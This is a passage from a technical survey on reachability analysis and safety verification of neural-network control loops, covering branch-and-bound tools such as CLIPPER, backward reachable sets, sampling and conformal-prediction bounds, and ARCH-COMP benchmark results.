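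The β-CROWN method solves this by adding the condition to the quantity it bounds. To find a lower bound for f where z ≥ 0, it picks β ≥ 0 and bounds f − βz. Wherever z ≥ 0, this is at most f, so the bound is valid for every such β, and the method searches for the β that makes it highest. In our example, when the first neuron is on, the next state is 0.5x + 0.5·ReLU(−x), which is at least 0.5x. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, this gives a lower bound of −0.5. Since z = x here, choosing β = 0.5 raises the bound to 0.5x − 0.5x = 0, which is the exact minimum for that part.

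In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues extended branch-and-bound to the closed loop with an algorithm called CLIPPER. It uses the joint bounds on controller and plant described earlier and can split neurons, starting sets and sets at intermediate steps.

Splitting trajectories by their state at an intermediate step has no counterpart when a network is checked alone. For example, CLIPPER can divide the trajectories of the 500-neuron car by their heading at step 15, one part with headings up to some value γ and the other with headings from γ up. Every trajectory belongs to at least one part, so proving both parts safe proves the whole set safe. Each part has a smaller range of headings at that step, which tightens the bounds on the plant and the controller from then on.

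A smaller range helps because linear bounds on a curved function can be much tighter there. For x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the tightest pair of parallel bounding lines is y = 0 and y = 1, a gap of 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, the lines y = x − 0.25 and y = x enclose it with a gap of 0.25. CLIPPER stores bounds for each plant function on a grid and derives such linear bounds from the grid points inside the current range. If a cut falls between two grid lines, CLIPPER extends each part to the nearest line. The parts then overlap, which wastes some computation but leaves no trajectory out.

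To choose a split, CLIPPER computes how sensitive the final bound is to each state variable and each neuron's input. It then splits the range of the most sensitive one, usually in the middle. Sensitivity is a rough guide, since a sensitive quantity might already have a very narrow range.

Akinwande and colleagues tested whether intermediate splits are worth the trouble. They stopped the algorithm after 96 pieces and compared the final reachable sets on the 500-neuron car and on a benchmark in which a network controls the orientation of a rigid body:

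| Benchmark | Where CLIPPER could split | Time | Volume of the final set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500-neuron car | Starting set only | 86 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 500-neuron car | Any step | 108 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rigid body | Starting set only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rigid body | Any step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

The volumes fell by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 with four and six state variables, respectively. The sets were therefore only about 8% narrower per variable on average, and computing them took 15 to 25% longer. The test doesn't show what splitting only the starting set would have achieved in the extra time.

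Another test compared CLIPPER's bounds on the car's equations with tighter ones. The equations contain products such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER bounds the whole product at once, whereas the tighter bounds come from bounding the cosine and the multiplication separately and then combining the results. At step 15, CLIPPER's sets had 3.3 times the volume, but the tighter ones took 7 times as long to compute. CLIPPER relies on speed and further splitting to make up for its looser bounds. The test involved no splitting, so it doesn't show which approach finishes a proof sooner.

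CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. In a first pass over the 500-neuron car benchmark, only 7 neurons were unstable, and most of the error came from the plant. By contrast, unstable neurons cause most of the difficulty in checking a large network on its own.

A harder case was a camera-based emergency braking system. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and simulated 5,000 runs per cell. For 3,868 cells, they found neither a collision nor a proof of safety. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 open. Some cells needed no analysis of the network, because drag alone stops a slow car in time if it is far enough away, whatever the network does. Akinwande and colleagues expect the open cells to need neuron splits.

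### Tightening from both sides

For linear systems without a network, Wetzlinger and colleagues have a method that refines an over-approximation and an under-approximation together. It controls the error ε, which is the largest distance from any point of the over-approximation to the true set. The method works as follows:

1. Guess a suitable ε from a few simulations.
2. Compute an over-approximation with an error of at most ε.
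3. Shrink it by ε on all sides to get an under-approximation.
4. Stop if the over-approximation proves the requirement or the under-approximation proves a violation.
5. Otherwise reduce ε to between 10% and 90% of its value and start again.

Shrinking works because the over-approximation extends at most ε beyond the true set. Any point inside the over-approximation and more than ε from its edge must therefore be in the true set. For instance, if the over-approximation is the interval from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the true set contains everything from −0.9 to 0.9.

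Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that the second step finishes in finite time for any ε above zero. Their proof relies on the fact that the error that accumulates from each time step shrinks with the square of the step's length. Halving the step length doubles the number of steps but quarters the error from each, so the total is halved. Each set must be computed directly from the starting set, because wrapping would invalidate the argument if each set were computed from the previous over-approximation.

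On a model of a module of the International Space Station with about 270 state variables, the method proved the safe versions safe in 4 and 75 seconds and proved violations of a stricter requirement in 10 and 191 seconds. Most of the other tools needed less time for the violations, in one case only 0.07 seconds, but they had only checked that they could not prove safety, which counts as undecided in the table at the start of this section.

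The under-approximation is empty if a state variable starts at an exact value and no disturbance affects it. The reachable set is then flat in that direction, and shrinking a flat set by any amount leaves nothing. This happened in a traffic example where the state included the car's planned path, which is known exactly. The method proved that example safe, but it could not have proved a violation. Wetzlinger and colleagues recommend using simulations to search for violations in such cases.

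The guarantee does not carry over directly to a loop with a neural network. Shorter time steps reduce the error from the plant, but not the error from the bend of an unstable ReLU. The two-neuron example has no time step to shorten, and only splitting or a better set representation can reduce its excess. For a linear system, the tool can also compute each set from the starting set with a single matrix, which it cannot do with a network in the loop.

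Shrinking can fail as well. At any moment, the reachable set of these linear systems is convex, so it has no dents or holes, but a network can give it both. Suppose the true set is a disc with a hole of radius 0.1 in the middle, and the over-approximation is the full disc. The error is 0.1, but shrinking the full disc by 0.1 still leaves the hole inside it, and the system cannot reach the hole. A neural loop therefore needs another way to get an under-approximation.

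### Working backward

Instead of following the system forward from the starting set, we can work backward from the unsafe set or the goal. As Bak and Tran's aircraft study did with collisions, this identifies the states from which trouble can arise. With disturbances, there are two different backward sets:

- The may-set contains the states from which at least one allowed course of disturbances leads into the target.
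- The must-set contains the states from which every allowed course of disturbances leads into the target.

For the toy cart, the target is everything at or beyond the wall at −1. The disturbance moves the cart by up to 0.1 per step, and the network also halves x when it is positive. This gives:

| Steps before the target | May-set | Must-set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x ≤ −0.9 | x ≤ −1.1 |
| 10 | x ≤ 0 | x ≤ −2 |
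| 12 | x ≤ 0.6 | x ≤ −2.2 |
| 13 | x ≤ 1.4 | x ≤ −2.3 |

The cart starts between 1 and 2. The may-set first meets this range at 13 steps, which agrees with the forward analysis. The may-set also shows that only carts starting between 1 and 1.4 can collide by then. The must-set never meets the starting range, so using it for an avoid requirement would hide the collision.

Unlike an avoid requirement, a reach requirement needs the must-set, because a state from which the system reaches the goal only with a favourable gust does not satisfy it. To prove avoidance, we over-approximate the may-set and check that it does not intersect the starting set. To prove arrival, we under-approximate the must-set and check that it contains the whole starting set.

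The two sets are easy to confuse. In a short paper from January 2026, Akinwande and colleagues defined only the must-set and used it for both requirements. The optimisation problem in that paper already computed a may-set, so the mistake was in the definition. FaBRIC, the full version from March, defines the two sets separately.

Going backward through a network is difficult because a ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so many inputs give the same output. FaBRIC over-approximates the may-set without inverting the network. It searches for the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which the next state can still lie in the target, using on/off variables to represent the ReLUs and linear pieces to enclose the plant's equations.

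The search starts with the system's whole operating range as the range of possible states. The enclosures are loose over such a large range, so the resulting box is too. FaBRIC then repeats the calculation with this box as the new range, stopping when a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1% or after ten rounds. For the rigid body, repeating the calculation reduced the volume by a factor of about 200. The final box was more than 2,900 times smaller than the one from an earlier tool and took less time to compute.

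To under-approximate the must-set, FaBRIC starts from this box. It can shrink the box towards its centre, or it can sample points, keep those whose successors all land in the target, and fit a smaller box among them. It then computes a forward over-approximation from the resulting candidate and accepts the candidate only if the over-approximation lies inside the target. Every state in an accepted box must therefore reach the target, so the box is an under-approximation of the must-set. Poor samples can make the accepted box small or make the search fail, but they can't make FaBRIC accept a box with a state that can miss the target.

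FaBRIC joins the two directions in the middle. It follows the system forward for most of the horizon and works backward for the last few steps:

- To prove arrival, the forward over-approximation at the meeting point must lie inside the must-set of the goal.
- To prove avoidance, the forward sets up to the meeting point must miss the unsafe set, and the last of them must also miss the may-sets for all remaining steps.

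The point of this is to avoid the last forward steps, where the computed set has often grown large. Each backward step takes more work than a forward step, so FaBRIC keeps at least three quarters of the horizon for the forward part. Akinwande and colleagues compared it with forward analysis alone, using three network sizes for each system:

| System | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid |
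| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORA | 2 to 3 s | 10 to 17 s | 6 to 9 s |
| Car | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 261 to 385 s | 260 to 409 s |
| Rigid body | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 7,350 to 10,659 s | 3,459 to 4,182 s |

For the car, FaBRIC ran only the last 3 of 50 steps backward, yet it checked each requirement in between a seventh and a quarter of the time forward analysis took. But one forward run can check both requirements, whereas FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. With its two times combined, FaBRIC is still two to four times faster for the car, but it takes up to twice as long as forward analysis for the rigid body and is never faster for TORA. The method is therefore most useful when forward analysis is slow and only one of the requirements needs checking.

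### When refinement doesn't end

All these refinements can go on forever if the true reachable set touches the boundary of the safe set. Suppose the safe set in the two-neuron example runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the same as the true next set. The system is safe, but boxes of width w give an upper limit of 0.5 + 0.5w. This is above 0.5 for every w, so no number of splits proves the requirement. Exact star sets prove it with a single split because they have no excess.

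The paired method for linear systems has the same problem. Wetzlinger and colleagues call their algorithm complete, but their theorem covers only errors ε above zero. If the true set touches the boundary of the safe set from inside, the under-approximation never leaves the safe set, but the over-approximation may extend slightly beyond it at every ε. If the true set meets the unsafe set in a single point, the system violates its requirement, but the under-approximation may never include that point.

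A known error bound makes an undecided result more useful. If an over-approximation with error at most ε overlaps the unsafe set, some trajectory comes within ε of that set. When ε is a millimetre, an engineer may care little whether a car touches a lane line or only comes that close. Tools for neural-network control loops usually provide no such bound, so an overlap could come from a near miss or from a very loose over-approximation.

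For a ReLU network alone, neuron splitting must end, because N neurons have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns and a linear program settles each one. Vincent and Schwager note that the number of patterns that occur is closer to N raised to the number of inputs. For 600 neurons, this is 360,000 with two inputs and about 78 trillion with five. In a closed loop with a nonlinear plant, fixing every neuron as on or off does not guarantee an answer, because the enclosure of the plant still has some error.

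Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so the worst case is hard even without a plant. This partly explains why a violation can come with one starting state that anyone can check quickly, whereas a proof of safety generally has no such short certificate. Limiting a tool's running time prevents an endless search, but the result is "unknown" if the tool reaches the limit.

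## What sampled trajectories can and cannot show

Papers on learned controllers often plot simulated states together with a computed set and the border of the safe region. Such a plot can support three different claims:

1. The samples lie inside the safe set. This means that none of the simulated runs violated the requirement.
2. The samples lie inside the computed set. This is a test of the software, because a sound over-approximation has to contain every simulated state.
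3. The computed set lies inside the safe set. If the computed set is a sound over-approximation, this is the proof, and it needs no samples.

A figure from Xiang and Johnson illustrates the second claim. For a small network with two inputs, two outputs, seven hidden neurons and random weights, they divided the input square into 100 cells, computed a rectangle of possible outputs for each cell, and plotted 5,000 random outputs on top. All 5,000 lay inside the rectangles. Any output outside them would have revealed an error in the method or the code. But the figure contains no safe set, so it doesn't show whether the network is safe.

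Containing all the sampled outputs doesn't show that a computed set is tight either, since the whole plane would also contain them. When Xiang and Johnson repeated the calculation with up to 2,500 cells, the rectangles covered a smaller area and still contained the 5,000 outputs. The samples do limit how loose the set can be, because they all belong to the true output set. The computed set therefore cannot extend beyond the true one by more than the gap between its edge and the nearest samples.

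The test can also miss an error. If a bug makes the computed set slightly too small, the test detects it only when a sample lands in the missing part.

### A violation between the samples

Suppose a predictor has one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLU neurons:

y = 2000·[ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3005) + ReLU(x − 0.301)].

The requirement is y ≤ 0.5. The output y is zero up to x = 0.3, rises to 1 at x = 0.3005, falls back to zero at x = 0.301 and stays there. So y exceeds 0.5 for x between 0.30025 and 0.30075, which is 0.05% of the input range.

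A grid with spacing 0.001 has 1,001 points, and the output is zero at all of them because the spike starts at 0.300 and ends at 0.301. Random sampling does a little better. Each sample has a 0.9995 chance of passing, so the chance that 1,000 samples all pass is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. A search that follows the slope of the output doesn't help much, since the slope is zero on 99.9% of the range.

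Interval analysis also fails, but it returns "undecided" rather than "safe". The three ReLUs lie between 0 and 0.7, 0 and 0.6995, and 0 and 0.699. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 2000 × (0.7 + 0.699) = 2798 and a lower bound of −2000 × 2 × 0.6995 = −2798, which are too wide to show whether the specification holds. A tool that then splits the neurons into on and off cases finds the violation immediately. The output is linear between the points where neurons switch on, so its maximum must be at one of those points or at an end of the input range.

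With more inputs, a violation can be much harder to find by sampling. If y₁ and y₂ are two such spikes on separate inputs, the network ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1) exceeds 0.5 only in a diamond of area 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. A million random samples all miss this diamond with probability 0.88.

The two methods therefore err in opposite directions:

| Method | Results if the model is safe | Results if the model is unsafe |
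| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | All samples pass | A sample fails, or all samples pass |
| Over-approximation | Proof of safety, or undecided | Undecided, or rarely a proof of violation |

Sampling tends to give false reassurance, because a batch of runs can miss a rare violation. An over-approximation of the reachable set is more likely to leave the question undecided, which can waste an engineer's time on a model that was safe all along.

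### How many samples support a claim

Samples can support an exact statistical claim. Suppose we choose a probability distribution for the starting states and disturbances, and let p be the probability that a random run violates the requirement. Then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than some limit ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. We therefore choose N large enough that

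(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, which means N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

If all N runs pass, we can say with confidence 1 − β that the violation probability is at most ε. For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.000001, this requires 13,809 runs.

| Limit on the violation probability | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9999% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 59 | 270 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |

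At ε = 0.001, dividing β by ten to raise the confidence adds only about 2,300 runs, whereas dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, which is the main attraction of this approach.

The 99.9999% confidence refers to the sampling procedure, not the probability that the model is safe. If the violation probability is above ε, a batch of N runs will pass with probability less than β. The runs must also be new. If an engineer retrains a controller until a particular batch passes, that batch no longer supports the bound.

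In the spike example, 1,000 samples without a violation support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of inputs violate the requirement. That claim is true, because the actual share is 0.05%. The stronger conclusion that the predictor always meets its requirement is false.

### The choice of distribution

A reachability analysis needs only the set of allowed disturbances, but the statistical bound also needs their probabilities. The toy cart can hit its wall on the 13th step, but the chance that it does depends heavily on these probabilities.

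Suppose the starting position is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and each step has an independent disturbance, uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. The probability of a collision by step 13 is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. We could simulate 13,809 runs, see no collision, and correctly conclude that at most 0.1% of runs collide.

Now suppose that the disturbance is a steady wind, uniformly distributed between the same limits but constant during each run. The probability of a collision rises to 0.43%, and 13,809 runs would include about 59 collisions. Both cases fit the same specification, and reachability analysis shows for both that the cart can hit the wall.

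An engineer who tests with independent disturbances has thus made an assumption about the wind, perhaps without noticing. More runs do not correct it.

### Building a set from samples

Samples can also help construct a set that contains most future states. This is useful when nobody has equations for the plant or the equations are too complicated for a reachability tool.

Scenario optimisation starts from a family of shapes, such as boxes, and finds the smallest one that contains all N sampled states. Because the method fits the set to these samples, it needs more of them than the simple bound suggests. *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) uses a standard condition for convex problems:

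ε ≥ (2/N)·(ln(1/β) + m),

where m is the number of parameters that define the shape. A box in six dimensions has 12 parameters, so ε = 0.001 and β = 0.000001 require about 51,600 samples instead of 13,809.

The holdout method instead builds the set from some of the samples and tests it on the rest. Since the test samples weren't used to build the set, the simple bound applies if they all pass. If k of them fail, the bound is the largest violation probability at which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability β.

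Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, tried this on a chaotic oscillator with 3,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹. Using half of the samples to construct the set and half to test it gave ε = 0.018 in 10 to 15 seconds. An earlier method, which builds the set from all 3,000 samples and then solves the problem again without each sample in turn to see which ones affect the set, gave ε = 0.035 after 22 minutes. The split has to be reasonably balanced. ε was 0.776 with only 10 samples for construction, because the set was too small, and 0.874 with only 10 for testing, because ten tests cannot establish a small ε at such high confidence.

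Conformal prediction calculates how large a margin an existing prediction needs. Each of n calibration runs gets a score, such as its largest distance from the predicted path. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking, so its score stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

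That probability is an average over all the batches of calibration runs one might have drawn, and coverage can be lower for a particular batch. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, give an example with n = 100 and α = 0.05, where the threshold is the fifth-largest score and covers less than 95% of new runs in 43.6% of batches. To get a guarantee that holds for at least 95% of batches, they use the second-largest score, which makes the final set 27% larger by volume. This stronger guarantee needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) runs, where 1 − δ is the confidence, which is the same formula as for N above.

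The three methods are closely related. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, show that conformal prediction and a version of scenario optimisation that discards the worst samples can produce identical sets. They also correct an error in an earlier comparison. Users of conformal prediction must choose α before they look at the calibration runs. Users who count the failures first and choose α to match need a stricter calculation, which gives a weaker bound than the holdout method does.

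### A tracking controller with 99.9% confidence

The difference between an average guarantee and one for a particular batch matters in practice. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, trained networks to steer a simple car model past three obstacles into a target area. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting regions. They scored each run by the total distance it strayed outside a series of safe boxes along the planned path, plus any distance by which it missed the target, and every run scored zero.

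With α = 0.001, the threshold is the 1000th smallest score (⌈0.999 × 1001⌉ = 1000), which is the largest score and equals zero. The paper concludes that any future run meets the requirement "at 99.9% confidence".

This is an average guarantee. If 0.1% of runs violated the requirement, a batch of 1,000 would still contain no violations with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37. One clean batch therefore supports a 0.1% limit on the violation rate with only 63% confidence. It supports a limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence and 1.4% with 99.9999% confidence. More simulations would easily fix this, because each took less than 0.03 seconds. Supporting a limit of 0.1% with 99.9999% confidence would require 13,809 clean runs, which would take about six minutes for each starting region.

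The distribution of the samples is a more serious limitation. Starting states were drawn uniformly from each region, and the disturbance at each step was drawn independently and uniformly from a range three times as wide as the specification's. The wider range made the test harsher, but independent disturbances partly cancel out over many steps, and in the worst case they may all push the car the same way.

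The paper calls its conformal test "formal verification", a term that usually means a proof for all trajectories. It also states that the controller has no formal guarantee of safe tracking. It does not attempt a reachability proof, on the grounds that current tools can handle only a few state variables and short horizons.

### When conditions change

Huang and colleagues measured how a conformal guarantee can fail under a new controller. They calibrated boxes around the states of a linear system with five state variables, using random starting states and inputs. The boxes contained 97.7% of new runs generated the same way. The researchers then started the system at a corner of its starting set and held the input at one end of its range, choosing the combination that carried the state farthest from its usual path. The boxes contained only 11.3% of these runs, although all starting states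 and inputs were still within the allowed sets.

With the paper's own method, the computed set contained nearly all runs under both conditions. The method fits a linear model to data and passes the whole starting set and all allowed inputs through the model as zonotopes. It uses conformal prediction only to bound the remaining difference between the model's forecast and the true state. That difference comes mainly from noise, whose distribution doesn't depend on the controller. The method therefore covers the worst case for starting states and inputs but treats noise statistically.

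The sets had about six times the volume of the boxes. The guarantee strictly covers only the conditions of the calibration data, because the fitted model's errors can grow elsewhere. Extending the guarantee to other controllers requires a bound on those errors.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines the two approaches for plants without known equations. It uses conformal prediction to bound the error of a learned model, and a network verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN to check the safety condition. Huang and colleagues stress that a separate bound for each time step is not enough, because if the bound for each of 50 steps holds with probability 99%, up to half of all trajectories could still break at least one. They therefore give each trajectory a single score, its largest error over all steps.

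### How far the set can be from the truth

A set that contains 99.9% of future states can still be a poor approximation of the reachable set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that the missing 0.1% may form a thin spike or a separate region far from the rest. An unsafe region could overlap just that missing part.

They ask how many independent samples are necessary to find the reachable set at time T to within a distance r everywhere. For the hardest systems in the class they study, any method needs at least

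(e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

samples to keep its probability of failure at or below δ. Here n is the number of state variables, R measures the size of the starting set, and L limits how fast nearby trajectories move apart. For LT = 1, R = 10r and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| State variables | Minimum number of samples |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 213 |
| 6 | 7.3 million |
| 12 | 46 trillion |

A particular system may need far fewer. But the table shows how 13,809 runs can be enough for a system of any size. Those runs limit the probability of the missed states, but not how far away those states are.

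Liu and colleagues also simulated a robot arm with two to four joints. At the rates they measured, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for two joints (four state variables) and 65 times as many for four joints (eight variables). Choosing starting states that are likely to extend the set, instead of drawing them at random, reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, but they still rise steeply with the number of variables.

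### Adding a sensitivity bound

Finitely many samples can prove a requirement if we also know how fast the output can change between them. A Lipschitz constant L bounds this rate, so the output changes by at most L times the change in input.

The spike's steepest slope is 2000, so L = 2000. On a grid with spacing h, every input is within h/2 of a grid point, so the output can exceed the nearest sample by at most 2000·h/2. With h = 0.001 and every sample equal to zero, the bound is y ≤ 1. That equals the spike's height and correctly leaves the requirement y ≤ 0.5 undecided. With h = 0.0005, samples that were all zero would prove the requirement, but this grid includes x = 0.3005, where the output violates it.

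The constant L must be a proven upper bound. A simple method multiplies the absolute weights along each path through the network and adds the results, which gives 2000 + 4000 + 2000 = 8000 for the spike. This bound is valid but four times too large, so it requires a grid four times as fine. Estimating L from samples is unsound. On the grid with spacing 0.001, neighbouring outputs never differ, so the estimate is L = 0, which would wrongly imply that the output is zero everywhere. Liu and colleagues warn that such estimates are generally not valid upper bounds, and that valid bounds for neural networks can take a lot of computation or be much too large.

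The 2017 method of Xiang, Tran and Johnson, which runs a network once per input box, is sound because it uses a proved bound of this kind. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to guide a calculation in interval arithmetic. Simulated outputs are known to be reachable, so no refinement can remove them from the computed set, and the tool can refine elsewhere. The guarantee comes from the interval arithmetic, so badly chosen samples can slow the calculation but cannot make the result wrong. On a robot arm model, this method needed about 3% of the computation of the 2017 method for the same result.

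Closed loops are harder because small differences can grow. If L = 1 per second for the closed loop, the distance between two trajectories can grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in 5 seconds, so starting states 0.01 apart could end up about 1.5 apart. A grid with 100 values for each of six state variables already has 10¹² points. Dietrich and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on the holdout method that enlarging the set to turn a probabilistic bound into a certain one always requires an extra assumption about the dynamics and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

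### When a probabilistic claim is the right one

Sampling only requires running the model, so it works for networks of any size, with any activation function, and even with secret weights. Akinwande and colleagues note that industry uses sampling widely because it scales. If a violation isn't too rare, simulation often finds one in seconds, and an enclosure of that single run can then confirm it. It therefore makes sense to simulate before attempting a proof. When every simulation passes but no tool can find a proof, as happens on some benchmarks, a statistical bound may be the strongest result available.

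In some problems, worst-case analysis cannot give a useful answer. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so if it affects every state variable, the system can reach any state, however unlikely, in a single step. The only useful question is then how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state.

Even with bounded noise, covering every possibility can make the computed reachable set much larger. Huang and colleagues compared their sets with those from a worst-case method, which covers every allowed noise sequence and every linear model consistent with the data. The worst-case sets had 2.6 times the volume for one type of noise and 47 million times the volume for another, because uncertainty about the model multiplied at each step in the second case.

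A probabilistic claim also fits requirements about frequency, such as a limit on how often a delivery robot may stop and ask for help. It can justify accepting a system that a worst-case analysis would reject. If the disturbances on the toy cart are independent, a collision probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ in 13 steps gives little reason to redesign it.

A limit on the failure probability, based on sampled runs, is the wrong claim when an opponent can choose the disturbance, or when the tests leave out disturbances that can push many steps in the same direction, such as a steady wind. It can also be too weak for a system that runs very often. A limit of 0.1% per run still allows 1,000 violations a day in a fleet that makes a million runs a day. To lower the limit to one in a billion at 99.9999% confidence, engineers would need 13.8 billion runs without a failure.

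## Results on benchmark systems

ARCH-COMP is the broadest comparison of what closed-loop tools can currently prove. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds. immrax uses intervals and polytopes. It treats every controller as reacting continuously, so its results are for slightly different systems.

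All four tools ran on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The organisers call the competition "friendly" and don't rank the tools. The times are only roughly comparable, because the tools use programming languages of different speeds and each team chose its own settings for each benchmark. They also exclude the work of finding those settings. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and no more than a thousand neurons.

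| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| TORA, stay in the box | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s | – |
| 500-neuron car | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s | – |
| Rigid body | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s | unclear |
| Airplane | violation, 6.8 s | violation, 6.1 s | violation, 1.9 s | – |
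| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | violation, 5.6 s | violation, 1.2 s | violation, 0.4 s | – |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | undecided | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
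| CartPole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | undecided | – | – |
| Docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |

A dash means the team reported no result. The rigid body entry for immrax is unclear because the competition report describes the benchmark as verified in its text but marks a violation in its results table.

The largest speed difference between two successful tools was on the quadrotor, where CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach. The drone has 12 state variables, and its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, mostly by dividing each of the three position coordinates into eight parts. Position does not appear in the drone's equations of motion, so it can affect the flight only through the controller. This suggests that much of the excess in CROWN-Reach's computed set came from the controller's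 response to position. JuliaReach's simulations looked correct, but its proof covers only the much smaller starting set described earlier. CORA and CROWN-Reach may not have proved quite the same thing, because the benchmark sets no deadline for reaching the right altitude.

The double pendulum results don't show which of the two controllers is safer, because each has a different requirement. In both cases, the two angles and two angular velocities all start between 1 and 1.3. The "less robust" controller must keep them between −1.7 and 2 for 1 second, and the "more robust" one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Only the "more robust" controller violates its requirement.

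In VerticalCAS, the aircraft's initial climb rate is −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 or −28.5 feet per second. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the system is safe for the first two rates and violates its requirement for the other two. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, the system is safe only for the first. CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and each took at most 0.4 seconds per case. Under the full requirement, the pilot can choose freely at every step, so these violations show that the system fails it for the last three climb rates. The results don't establish whether the system meets it for −19.5, because moving closer at every step isn't necessarily the most dangerous sequence of choices.

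The organisers used the same benchmarks and the same type of server in 2025, so the two rounds are directly comparable. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, report almost the same verdicts for the four returning tools. The main change is that JuliaReach became faster after its developers reworked its Taylor model software. Its time for the double pendulum proof fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its time for TORA fell from 232 seconds to 66. A fifth tool, NNV, took part only in 2025. It proved the single pendulum's requirement in 99 seconds after splitting the starting set into 1,400 pieces, while JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds.

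### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers have the same task and the same size (two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons). They differ only in that one was trained in the ordinary way and the other with set-based training. CORA took 180 times as long for the ordinary controller as for the set-based one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-based one. JuliaReach, immrax and NNV could prove the requirement only for the set-based controller.

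Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of training in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions and learns from the rewards. Their method also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the total future reward for a given state and action. Ordinary training passes one state at a time through these networks. Wendl and colleagues instead represent a small box around the state as a zonotope and pass it through the controller, which gives a zonotope that contains all the resulting actions.

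Each update of the controller then has two aims. It moves the centre of the action set towards actions with a higher predicted reward, and it makes the set smaller. A controller that always returned the same action would have the smallest possible set, but it would earn little reward, so the two aims have to be balanced. The critic has a similar loss:

½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln w.

Here c is the centre of the critic's output set and w its width, y is the reward the critic should predict, ε is the half-width of the box of states, and η sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving the width reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the set is large or small.

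Smaller action sets help a verifier in two ways. The controller responds less to small differences between states, so the closed loop adds less uncertainty at each step. Narrower sets inside the network also reduce approximation errors, which makes the enclosure of the network tighter. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the idea for networks outside a control loop, to make fast, polynomial-time verification methods precise enough to succeed.

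Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers for input errors up to 9 times larger than they could with standard training. In their version of the navigation task, the controller's readings contain small errors, and the controller with standard training can hit the obstacle. The competition's version has no such errors and both controllers are safe, so the training affected only how hard it was to prove safety.

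CORA benefited most from this training method, which some of CORA's developers helped create, but the set-trained controller was also much easier to verify with tools from other groups that use different set representations. An engineer who cannot get a proof may therefore do better to retrain the controller than to wait for a better tool.

### CLIPPER and other tools in discrete time

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues compare their branch-and-bound algorithm, CLIPPER, with five other tools. They use discrete-time versions of nine of the 12 competition systems, leaving out the double pendulum, VerticalCAS and CartPole. TORA has three instances and navigation has two, so there are 12 instances in total.

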